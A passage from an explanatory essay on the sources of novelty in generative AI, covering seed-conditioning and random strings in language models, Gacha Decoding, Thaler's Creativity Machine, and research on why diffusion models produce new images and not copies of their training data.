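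The sibling-discovery task keeps only that structure. There are five "parents", which stand in for punchlines, and each has 500 "children". A valid output names two children of the same parent, then the parent. The model has to infer which children belong to which parent from examples alone. Gemma, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, was given 50,000 of about 1.25 million possible examples.

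The researchers then generate a set $T$ of outputs and compute what they call algorithmic creativity:

$$\hat{\mathrm{cr}}(T)=\frac{\mathrm{uniq}\left(\{s\in T \mid \neg\,\mathrm{mem}_S(s)\wedge \mathrm{coh}(s)\}\right)}{|T|}$$

Here $\mathrm{coh}(s)$ means that output $s$ obeys the rule, $\mathrm{mem}_S(s)$ means that it appears in the training set $S$, and $\mathrm{uniq}$ counts the different outputs that remain. In the paper's worked example, a model produces eight outputs. Three break the rule, two copy training examples, and one repeats another output. The remaining two give a score of 2/8, or 0.25.

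Random choices cannot win this test, although random words won the Divergent Association Task. A program that picked two children and a parent at random would obey the rule only about once in 25 tries. But coherence is a very weak proxy for value, and Nagarajan and colleagues say the skills they measure are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient.

Their first finding concerns training. A language model normally learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. In this task, that makes the parent easy to predict, because the model has already seen both children and only has to look up what they share. It gets no practice in choosing the parent first, so it has to learn directly which children go together. That could take on the order of 1.25 million examples, one for every pair, while a model that planned the parent in advance would need only the 2,500 links between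 parents and children. When the researchers trained Gemma partly on predicting all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones, its score rose nearly fivefold on this task and on a harder one about finding triangles in a network. The normally trained version had lost most of its points by copying the training data.

### Ten random letters

Seed-conditioning adds noise to the model's input. The researchers put a string of random capital letters, usually ten, in front of every training example, with no connection between the letters and the example. To get something new from the trained model, they give it a string it has never seen and let it continue. Even if the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), different strings give different outputs, though repeating a string repeats its output.

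Deterministic choices can produce varied output because the model's scores for the next token depend on all the text so far, including the random letters. A different string of letters changes the scores, so a different token may score highest. All the randomness enters before the model generates its first token, and everything after that is a fixed calculation, much as a pseudo-random generator computes a long sequence from a seed.

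It is much less obvious why the results make sense, since training on arbitrary pairs of strings and examples might only have taught the model to memorize the pairs. One model did memorize them, and reproduced the training data perfectly when given the training strings. But when given new strings, it still produced valid combinations that were not in the data.

Gemma scored highest with seed-conditioning, and longer strings of random letters helped. Without the strings, it scored almost zero even when the program sampled tokens at random, apparently because it kept giving the same original answer.

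Nagarajan and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they call speculative. If randomness is added only at the output, the model's scores for the first token have to reflect every joke it might tell. With a random string in the input, the model may be able to choose one joke and compute the tokens only for that one. They also write of the usefulness of arbitrary strings, "We do not understand this presently."

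If the conjecture is right, the advantage comes from what a network can easily learn. In principle, sampling token by token could produce exactly the same variety, because any set of probabilities over whole texts can be split into probabilities for the first token, then for the second given the first, and so on.

Some of the advantage also comes from a limit on which tokens the model can choose. In a smaller model, GPT-2, seed-conditioning beat ordinary sampling on the two tasks about links only when the program limited every draw to the 50 highest-scoring tokens. With no prefix, the first token is always drawn from the same 50, and adding random letters changes which 50 they are. This can't explain the advantage in Gemma, which had no such limit. But seed-conditioning also needs special training, and it didn't make news summaries more varied or help a diffusion model that writes text. This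 evidence alone gives little reason to expect much from it in ordinary writing.

### Random strings for large models

People who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told large models to write down a random string and then derive their choice from it. The researchers began with coin flips, because a model asked to flip a fair coin many times tends to favour one side. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to equal numbers of heads and tails, almost matching a pseudo-random generator.

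The models came up with their own ways to use the string, commonly by adding up the numerical codes of its characters and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The codes for "kQ7" are 107, 81 and 55, which add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. This method works even if the model is bad at writing random strings. Suppose each character has a 60 percent chance of having an odd code, independently of the others. The sum of three characters is then odd 50.4 percent of the time, and with longer strings the figure gets even closer to 50 percent.

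The randomness here still comes largely from sampling tokens. But the program samples them where any character will do, so an unlikely one does no damage. Arithmetic on those characters then influences a decision that affects the whole answer.

The method also helped on open-ended requests. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the same request eight times, it gave an average of 4.70 distinct answers at its usual temperature of 0.6, 5.57 at temperature 1 and 6.19 with the string. Temperature 1 scored slightly higher overall on the benchmark's separate utility measure, but the string scored highest on both measures for creative requests. For those requests, the model tended to write a template and fill its gaps using different parts of the string. For most others, it listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may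 get the arithmetic wrong.

### Dice for ideas

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the random choices to an outside program. The method is named after Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. When asked for a story about a dog, the model first lists the decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting, the dog's role and the narrator. It then lists several settings, and a random number generator picks one. If the pick is historical Japan, the model lists roles that a dog could have there, and the generator picks again. This repeats for the remaining decisions, and then the model writes the story.

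Geng and colleagues compared this with random sampling of tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different answers. They counted only answers whose quality was at least 95 percent of the average for ordinary answers. The table shows the scores for 128 answers per request.

| What chance decides | Chat | Creative writing |
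|---|---|---|
| Ideas (Gacha Decoding) | 10.08 | 9.44 |
| Tokens, temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 |
| Tokens, temperature 3, top 20 only | 3.46 | 0.44 |
| Tokens, temperature 5, top 20 only | 2.15 | 0.03 |

The method kept its variety even with greedy decoding, when the random generator is the only source of chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists without the generator, its variety score on chat requests fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because it kept choosing options near the middle of the list. Making each decision without regard to the earlier ones also reduced variety, to a score of 7.96. For example, a story set in ancient Rome can lead to gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, which might never appear in a general list of plots.

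The string method did far worse in this comparison. On chat requests, Opus 4.8 needed nearly 38 times as many answers to cover the same range when it got a random string in the prompt. This test differs slightly from Misaki and Akiba's method, in which the model writes the string itself. Counting answers also favors Gacha Decoding, since each of its answers takes a plan and several lists before the writing begins. Another limitation is that language models judged the quality. Even so, these details are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference on chat requests.

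### Changing the subject

Interrupting a model can have some of the same effects as adding noise, without any randomness. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) gave base models, which are trained only to continue text, a single opening sentence and had them continue it for 4,500 tokens. Without intervention, the main model soon began repeating itself, in one case writing "Highly recommended" over and over for 2,000 tokens. A penalty on recently used tokens stopped the exact repetition, but the text remained predictable.

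Ono Filho then had the program insert a few words at fixed intervals, as if the model had written them. In one run, the model was writing about a baker counting loaves when the program inserted "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and the model went on to write about an old woman whose cat kept falling ill and recovering. Claude Opus 5 rated short passages for surprise from 0 to 10. Each passage began 32 tokens after an insertion, so it contained only the model's own words. All the runs in the table used the repetition penalty.

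| Inserted every 300 tokens | Average surprise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 |
| A paragraph break | 1.47 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 |
| A new subject | 2.90 |
| A new subject, with most earlier text removed | 3.75 |

In the controls, repeating the opening sentence or a piece of the model's own earlier text did no better than leaving the text alone, so breaking up the text or inserting words is not enough by itself. Removing most of the text before the interruption raised the score, so the model doesn't need that text.

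Another check found a flaw in the measurements. The program rotated through the same four sentences, and when one returned, the model often copied what it had written the last time. The judge saw only the previous 600 tokens, so it often scored old text as new. Without the copied passages, new subjects still raised surprise by about 1.2 points over the penalty alone. But with interruptions every 150 tokens, the apparent gain in how well the text connected distant ideas shrank from 2.37 points to 0.71. A replication planned in advance, with ten new opening sentences, again found more surprise, by 1.48 points on all passages and 0.82 on those that were not copies.

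It is less clear whether these scores reflect invention. A woman with a sick cat is bound to be unexpected after a long passage about a baker, and a person wrote the words that changed the subject. The local gains also didn't produce a better document. Text with a new subject every 150 tokens scored 0.10 for surprise when judged as a whole, against 1.40 for uninterrupted text, because it read as a series of fresh starts.

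The same thing happened when the task was to write rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, where results can be measured. Inserting suggestions to try a new angle raised the number of distinct working rules per run from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best rule was no better. Also removing the earlier text brought only a tiny improvement.

Ono Filho had also tried to increase novelty at the token level, with a sampler that favours words far in meaning from the recent text. It roughly doubled the share of four-token sequences absent from the training data but made no detectable difference to the ideas.

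### Thaler's Creativity Machine

The American inventor Stephen Thaler put noise inside the network in the 1990s. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In a 1996 article on the website of his company, Imagination Engines, Thaler describes holding a trained network's input constant and making small random changes to its weights. The output, which would otherwise stay the same, begins to vary.

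Thaler's simplest example is a network that has learned to turn an angle into a point on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$. With the input fixed at 45 degrees and no noise, the network gives about (0.71, 0.71). Thaler reports that mild noise in the network mostly moves the point along the circle, to somewhere like (0.6, 0.8), as if the angle had changed. Stronger noise pushes it off the circle. He concludes that mild noise produces new examples that obey the rule the network has learned, and stronger noise relaxes the rule.

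This depends on which weights change. A connection that leads only to $x$ can't move $y$, so changing it takes the point off the circle. For instance, raising $x$ alone from 0.71 to 0.81 makes the sum of squares about 1.15. In a later paper, Thaler says that disturbing the inputs keeps the output consistent with what the network has learned, while disturbing the weights makes the output start to depart from it.

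The Creativity Machine adds a second network as a critic. The critic learns from examples to score the first network's outputs, and the system saves those with high scores. Imagination Engines' *IEI Patents* dates the first US patent to August 1997. An abstract of a related British patent covers noise in the inputs as well as in the weights. A 2008 patent describes a version in which both networks start untrained and learn together.

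Thaler's article gives some evidence that the first network can produce plausible new examples. After training on twelve poses of a volunteer, it produced stick figures in believable new poses. After training on about 200 chemical formulas, it produced real formulas outside that set, such as hydrogen peroxide. A critic trained on the hardness of 200 compounds then picked out candidates for very hard materials, including cubic boron nitride and boron carbide. People already knew both materials, so they were new only relative to the training data. The machine also proposed some polymers of carbon, boron and beryllium, but the article reports no attempt to make them.

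The article also does not test whether the noise was needed. Thaler concedes that about 100 elements give only 10,000 simple pairs, few enough for a computer to go through in order and pass to the critic. He argues that orderly search becomes hopeless for larger classes, such as compounds of carbon and hydrogen. Turing made the same argument for using chance, and it is a good one, but it does not apply to the experiment with hard materials, which used simple pairs.

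Thaler also proposed the machine as a possible model of human creativity and the stream of consciousness. Citing his own work, he said that the rhythm of its output was "identical" to that of human thought. The plausible stick figures and chemical formulas it produced are not evidence for either claim.

The claims grew with DABUS, which Thaler later went to court to have recognised as an inventor. Weber's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* gives the full name as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". DABUS largely drops the pairing of generator and critic. Imagination Engines says that many separate networks join into chains that represent ideas, and that simulated neurotransmitters either strengthen a new chain or break it up for reuse. Noise stimulates the chains to form variations. When the patent came out in 2019, the company called it "arguably the successor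 to deep learning". But a patent protects a design and doesn't measure how inventive or sentient the machine is.

### Noise inside a language model

Researchers have since tried internal noise in language models, with proper comparisons. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, needed many different short stories to test how well children read Arabic. Each story could be at most 60 words long and needed simple vocabulary and a clear beginning, middle and end. They added random numbers to the signals that pass between the layers of five small models as the models wrote, without changing the models' weights. They scaled the noise to the usual size of each model's signals and reduced it as the story went on, so that it would affect the plot more than the ending.

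Where the noise was added mattered even inside the network. Noise added to the main signal after a layer made the stories more varied, with little loss in quality or reading level. Noise added halfway through a layer, to the output of the part that draws on earlier words, was unreliable until the researchers made its strength depend on how narrowly the model's attention was focused on a few of those words. Sampling at a temperature of 1.8 made the stories harder to read, and several models' output broke down into repetition or nonsense. Khalid and colleagues didn't tune the temperature for each model, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap between sampling and adding noise.

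### The same roll of the dice

Suppose a program rolls a ten-sided die once. If the roll picks one of the ten most likely words after "The moon rose over the", the poem gets a different landscape. If it picks one of ten plots, nearly everything in the story changes. The amount of chance is the same in both cases, but the choice of plot has a larger effect because more of the text depends on it.

None of these experiments kept the amount of randomness fixed while changing where it was added, and they used different models and measures of novelty. The Gacha Decoding results are still informative, because greedy decoding with dice used far less randomness than ordinary sampling but produced more variety. Ordinary sampling draws a random number for every token, while greedy decoding with dice needs only about one roll per decision.

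Noise added early can also fail. Thaler's larger disturbances pushed points off the circle, and Gemma could use random letters only after special training. Noise helps when most of the alternatives it can reach are worth having, but it doesn't create them. In sibling discovery, they come from links learned in training; in Gacha Decoding, from the model's own lists; and in the interrupted stories, partly from four phrases that Ono Filho wrote.

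## If an image model starts from noise, where does its novelty come from?

A diffusion model, the common type of image generator, starts each picture from random numbers, so it seems to be the strongest example for the idea that novelty comes from chance. Reynal (2021), in *Entre processus stochastiques et métriques d’évaluation*, argues for that idea about creative AI in general. On this view, a trained model is only a set of statistics about existing works. If Bach follows a C major chord with A minor more often than with any other chord, the model makes A minor the most probable chord after C major. The statistics contain no rule for producing a new piece, so engineers have to add a random number generator to sample one.

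Reynal concludes that such systems get novelty only from random numbers, and that whatever they draw conforms to what people have already made. Diffusion models are a good test of both claims because researchers can calculate exactly what a perfectly trained one would do with its noise.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The program represents an image as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels. During training, it takes an image from its collection and adds a random number to each entry in the list. The variance of the noise, $s$, is the average square of these random numbers. The picture looks grainy when $s$ is small and is no longer visible when $s$ is large.

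A neural network receives the noisy image and has to output the clean one. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared error over many images and noise levels. Usually, several clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the output with the smallest expected error is their average, with likelier images counting more.

This average also gives a direction in which to change the noisy image, called the score:

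$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\hat{x}(x)-x}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the noisy image and $\hat{x}(x)$ is the average clean image. The score points in the direction that would most quickly make $x$ more probable as a noisy version of a real image.

To generate a picture, the program reverses the process. It starts with a field of pure noise. At each step, it has the network estimate the score, moves the image slightly in that direction and lowers $s$ a little, repeating until $s$ reaches zero. Some versions add a little fresh noise at each step. In the others, the starting field completely determines the picture, which is why the same seed gives the same image.

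### Why a perfect model only copies

A network that minimised its training error completely would average over the training images alone, because they are the only clean images it has received. The formula for this average is

$$\hat{x}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2s}}$$

where $x_i$ is a training image and $\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the noisy image. The weights $w_i$ have the same form as the softmax that language models use, with the noise variance in place of the temperature. A lot of noise gives a blend of many images. As the noise falls towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, just as a very low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the likeliest token.

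Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the smallest possible example, in which each "image" is a single number and the training data are just +1 and −1. The formula then reduces to

$$\hat{x}(x)=\tanh(x/s)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. Suppose the noisy value is 0.1. With a noise variance of 1, the average is also about 0.1, so the score is almost zero and the point hardly moves. With a variance of 0.05, the average is about 0.96 and the score is about 17, a strong pull towards +1. If the program then lowers the variance to 0.045 in one step, the point moves to about 0.14 and the average rises to 0.997. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the same feedback for whole images. The closer a picture gets to one training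 image, the more weight that image receives, and the harder it pulls.

The point therefore ends at +1, as does every point that starts above zero, and every point that starts below zero ends at −1. The random start only determines which of these two outcomes occurs. The same is true of real pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers. A model trained perfectly on them would start from 3,072 random numbers and always end on one of those photographs.

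So Reynal's first claim can't be right as it stands, since this model has plenty of randomness but produces nothing new relative to its training data. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* quotes the physicist Giulio Biroli on the paradox: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

### From copying to new faces

Real networks memorize when they have few examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces. With up to 100 photographs, the networks generated near-copies of them. With 1,000, the results still resembled a training photograph but had distorted areas. With 100,000, the networks generated new faces. They also removed noise equally well from unfamiliar photographs and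 training photographs, which is what researchers usually mean by generalization.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then gave the same starting noise to two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs. The networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the photographs in either set. If new faces came from accidental errors, the two networks should have made different ones. The noise determined which face appeared, but the face must also depend on what the networks had in common, such as their design and the general statistics of face photographs.

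Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that simple statistics account for much of this agreement. They calculated what a model would generate if it used only the average face and the way pixel values vary together. This calculation gave pictures that looked like those from two kinds of trained network when all started from the same noise. When Wang and colleagues divided the photographs so that these statistics differed between the two sets, the networks agreed much less. This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because it shows what happens when the two sets no longer share these statistics.

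A model that generalizes can still copy some of its training images. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux et al., 2025) cites several studies in which large diffusion models reproduced individual training images, including licensed photographs and trademarked logos.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether chance in training might produce novelty. In training, the program adds noise to an image, and the network's target is that particular image rather than an average of clean images. Similar noisy images can therefore have quite different targets, and one theory held that this scatter is what prevents memorization. The researchers studied flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. With real photographs, they found that the scatter disappears early in the process, because a single training image soon gets almost all the weight in the average. They then trained networks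 on targets averaged over as many as 1,000 images, which reduces the scatter. The results were no worse, and by the usual measures slightly better, so the scatter can't be the main cause of generalization.

The networks produced new images because they failed to match the exact formula. A network trained on 10 images matched it closely and copied those images. With about 3,000 or more training images, the networks matched it less closely and their pictures differed more from the training data.

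To find out when the failure matters, Bertrand and colleagues used the exact formula for the first part of the process and the trained network for the rest, always starting from the same 256 noise fields. Switching a fifth of the way through gave pictures as new as those the network makes on its own, but switching two fifths of the way through gave almost exact copies of training images, which is what the formula produces. A network therefore has to depart from the formula early to produce anything new. Error alone doesn't explain why these networks produce faces, since most departures from the formula would produce rubbish.

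### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. These networks have two limits. Locality means each output pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies.

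Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. It computes the same kind of weighted average as before, but compares patches instead of whole images. Because of locality, one area of the picture can come to match a patch from one training image while a distant area matches a patch from another. Equivariance also allows a patch to end up somewhere other than its original position. Without locality, equivariance would give only shifted copies of whole training images.

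Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. In a finished picture, every pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it. A lone black pixel on white fails this test. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the one in the middle. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges join, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes pass. An exact model trained on the same two images could generate only those two.

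The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their equations and to trained convolutional networks, using small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces. For the best-matching network on each collection, the median $r^2$ was about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match between pixel values. The equations involve no training, although the researchers set the patch size at each stage by measuring trained networks.

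The equations' predictions include mistakes that the networks also made, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so whether one area turns into a leg can't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture affect each other. For one such network, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact formula that only copies. Its pictures often looked like the patch mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. The improvement over 0.48 is a better measure of what the patches explain than the full 0.77, because the copying formula reaches 0.48 with the wrong mechanism. Wang and colleagues' simple statistics probably account for part of the match, because they largely determine how a picture made from given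 noise will look.

### Filling the gaps between examples

Chen, a researcher at Google, attributes novelty to a different kind of error. In the example with +1 and −1, when there is little noise, the exact average changes from nearly −1 to nearly +1 within a narrow band around zero. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope, especially when trained with weight decay, a common method that penalises large weights.

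Chen models the result as a score that is accurate within some distance $\delta$ of each training point and follows a straight line between those two zones. Solving the equations shows that a point $x$ on the straight part ends at $x/(1-\delta)$. The table compares the two kinds of score for points at a noise variance of 0.05, with $\delta$ set to 0.2. (In Chen's model, $\delta$ then shrinks as the noise does.)

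| Noisy value | Ends at, with the exact score | Ends at, with the smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.625 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 | +1 |

The smoothed score lets the random start select from a continuous range of new values, where the exact score allowed only two.

Smoothing can produce new points without blurring everything. Chen shows that when the two training points lie on a line in a higher-dimensional space, the noisy points still fall onto the line, but smoothing lets them stop at new places along it. By contrast, stopping the exact process early leaves the training points with some noise still on them.

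Chen also trained networks on points around a circle. The generated points lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points, forming a polygon. With four evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is 0.71 from the centre, but with twelve it is 0.97. The generated points therefore all fall near the circle only if the training points are close enough together.

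This helps reconcile Chen's account with the experiment in which Bertrand and colleagues switched from the exact formula to the network. If the switch comes when the noise variance is 0.0001, nearly every point is already within a few hundredths of +1 or −1, so smoothing can produce only a near-copy.

This account is harder to apply to photographs. Averaging two pictures of cats pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than a picture of a new cat. New pictures would have to lie on a curved surface of plausible images. Chen's experiments with curved surfaces used at most 20 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Placing patches from different images side by side avoids the double exposure, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts belong together.

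### Does the design or the data set the limits?

Kamb and Ganguli trace locality to the network's design, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace it to the training images. If the most useful information about a pixel lies nearby, a network can learn to depend mainly on nearby pixels even when its design doesn't force it to.

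Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that both explanations are incomplete. They trained several versions of a standard convolutional network on the same 1,000 face photographs and started them from the same noise. A pooling layer shrinks the image inside the network, so adding pooling layers makes each output pixel depend on a larger area. Channels are the separate features the network computes at each position.

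| Version of the network | What it generated |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training photographs |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges joined | Pictures that ignore where features belong |

The data were the same throughout, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. Patch size alone can't explain them either, because the networks that produced blurred faces and misplaced features had the same patch size as the standard one. Levine and Weiss also trained networks without any locality. One with hidden layers of 1,000 units copied its training photographs, while smaller ones with 500 and 100 units generated new but less detailed pictures. Limits other than locality can therefore produce novelty too. Levine and Weiss conclude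 that a model succeeds only when its limits suit the kind of images it must produce.

Their training set was small, and the network's design may matter most when data are scarce. With 30,000 faces in each set, Wang and colleagues got similar pictures from a convolutional network and a transformer, a design built around attention. With enough data, different designs may produce similar results, as long as none is badly unsuited to the task.

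The patch-based theories are also more alike than the argument suggests. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) wrote several of them, including those of Kamb and Ganguli and of Lukoianov and colleagues, as versions of one formula. In each version, a pixel either counts fully in a comparison or not at all. Niedoba and colleagues let its influence vary gradually instead, which brought all three versions they tested closer to a trained network. So sharp-edged patches are a useful approximation, but in real networks a pixel's influence seems to vary more gradually.

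*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the patch theory to data that can take only a few separate values. Noise replaces some pixel values with random ones, and the theory compares patches by counting the pixels that differ. On CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to eight values, the theory's most likely pixel value matched a trained network's 92 percent of the time with three-by-three-pixel patches and 82 percent of the time with seven-by-seven patches. Larger patches have far more possible contents, so a training set covers a smaller share of them.

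The theory worked less well for masked diffusion, which hides pixels instead of scrambling them. The exact formula uses only training patches that match every visible pixel, so it gives no answer when there are none, whereas a trained network still gives one. Bechara and colleagues matched the networks more closely in nearly all their tests by also counting patches that fit imperfectly. But they had to set how much mismatch to allow by fitting it to the trained networks, so this version describes the behaviour more than it explains it.

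Bechara and colleagues conclude that creativity is "not a failure to learn the data", while Kamb and Ganguli say that originality must come from failing at the training objective. The two statements are compatible. A collection of face photographs is a small sample of possible faces, so a network that reproduces the sample exactly has learned little about faces in general. New faces count as errors under the training objective, but they still look like faces.

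### What the noise chooses

Once training ends, the network determines which picture would follow from every possible starting field of noise. Drawing the noise selects one of those pictures. Without different starting fields there would be no variety, so Reynal is right that the program needs something from outside the model. As with language models, pseudo-random numbers are enough, because the field only has to look like the noise used in training.

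Reynal might answer that a possible picture is not yet a picture, and that nobody would see this one without the random draw. That is true, but the picture also requires electricity, and neither the draw nor the electricity explains why the result is a new face instead of a copy or a grey blur.

Reynal's second claim, that the output conforms to what already exists, is more accurate, though not quite right, since black and white stripes conform to neither of the two training images. But every pixel in the stripes takes its colour from the middle of a training patch, and Chen's new points all lie between old ones. These theories explain what Boden calls combination and exploration, but not anything like Schoenberg's decision to do without a home key. They also describe small networks, and Biroli told Quanta Magazine that the patch theory is "not the whole story". Language models, for example,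 also produce new combinations but don't rely on locality and equivariance.

The article in Quanta Magazine presents the creativity of diffusion models as a deterministic process, but a work can be predictable and still creative. Boden imagines a psychologist who predicts a composer's next symphony, and the symphony is no less creative for it. Predictability is an even weaker objection here, because Kamb and Ganguli need the whole training set and the exact starting noise to predict a picture, and then have to remove the noise step by step themselves. This is closer to making the picture again than to foreseeing it. Their success does weaken the argument that these models are creative because nobody can explain how their pictures arise, since they have largely explained it for small convolutional networks.

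### Creativity or generalization?

These researchers mostly use "creativity" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In slides for a 2025 conference, Kamb and Ganguli use it for new images that combine features of the training data while remaining consistent with it. Levine and Weiss mean realistic images that differ from the training data. Chen calls filling the gap between examples "meaningful creativity" in its simplest form. In *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (2026), Chen writes that the creativity of these models "might actually be a predictable mathematical result".

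All of this is generalization by a system that produces pictures. A program also generalizes when it estimates the price of a house it has no record of, but nobody calls its estimate creative. The definitions resemble the standard definition of creativity in psychology, but with realism or consistency instead of value. These are very weak forms of value, since nearly any snapshot of a stranger is new and realistic, just as a believable photograph of a person who doesn't exist is.

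Bertrand and colleagues use "creativity" in an even weaker sense. In their switching experiment, they measure it as the average visual difference between a generated picture and the closest training image. That works for comparing versions of one model, which all produce recognisable pictures. As a general measure, it would have the same fault as the Divergent Association Task, because static would also score highly for being very different from every photograph.

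Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher who studies diffusion models, suggested in the Quanta article that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", since people also assemble what they have seen, heard and dreamed. That may be true, but none of these experiments measured people. Two processes can both combine old parts and still choose those parts differently. Painters, for example, don't normally make the mistake of giving trousers the wrong number of legs.

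## Does reacting strongly to small changes make a system more inventive?

A perfect diffusion model trained on only +1 and −1 can output only those two numbers. Moving the starting value from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the output, while moving it from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output from −1 to +1. That second change has the largest possible effect, but the output is still one of the training numbers.

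Noise sensitivity is how much a small disturbance changes a system's output. Suppose someone wants a story about a lighthouse keeper but types "keener" by mistake. A system that damps disturbances writes the story it would have written without the typo. A system that amplifies them erratically writes gibberish. A third system writes a coherent story about a lighthouse where a keener, a woman whom Irish families once paid to wail at funerals, mourns a drowned crew. People who link sensitivity to invention have the third system in mind, but measuring how much the text changed would not distinguish it from the second.

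### Chaos and hash functions

A very short rule can amplify small differences. It starts with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with $4x(1-x)$. The table shows the results for two starting numbers that differ by 0.0001.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
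| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

After about a dozen steps, the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the usual formula for this kind of growth:

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is the gap after $t$ steps, and $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, never settles into a repeating pattern, and has a positive exponent. For this rule, $\lambda$ is about 0.69, so the gap doubles at each step on average. Doubling 0.0001 twelve times gives about 0.41, which is a large part of the distance between 0 and 1.

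But the rule only produces numbers between 0 and 1, and in the long run nearly every starting value leads to the same parts of that range in the same proportions. The sensitivity changes when each value appears without expanding the set of possible values.

A hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length, is even more sensitive. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string starting with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one starting with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in memory. Programmers use these strings to check whether a file has changed, but the strings don't express any ideas.

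Sensitivity to small changes is therefore not sufficient for creativity. It isn't necessary either, since a mathematician who finds a new proof is still creative even if small changes to her day would not have stopped her from finding it.

### The edge of chaos

If damping small changes leads to sameness and amplifying them leads to disorder, invention might lie somewhere in between. The computer scientist Christopher Langton popularised this idea in 1990 with his work on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same rule, according to their neighbours' states. Langton varied the share of the rule's entries that lead to an active state rather than a resting one. Patterns soon died out or froze when the share was low, and became disordered when it was high. Near the transition, some structures lasted a long time, moved and interacted. Langton argued that a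 system in this state could store and transmit information, which computation requires.

This is a claim about computation, and the early evidence for it was mixed. In 1988 Norman Packard bred automata to solve a simple task and reported that the successful rules gathered near the transition. Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993 and did not get the same result. More recent support comes from a 2004 study by Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger, cited by Jaca and colleagues, in which the computing ability of certain neural networks peaked near the boundary between order and chaos.

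*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two older families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which produce coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures. Below that range they repeat themselves, and above it they become incoherent. The range may be wider in newer models, some of which still returned tidy word lists at temperature 2. These results make it plausible that an inventive system has to avoid both extremes, but because they concern coherence rather than novelty, they don't show that new ideas become more common near the boundary.

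### Eighty answers at temperature zero

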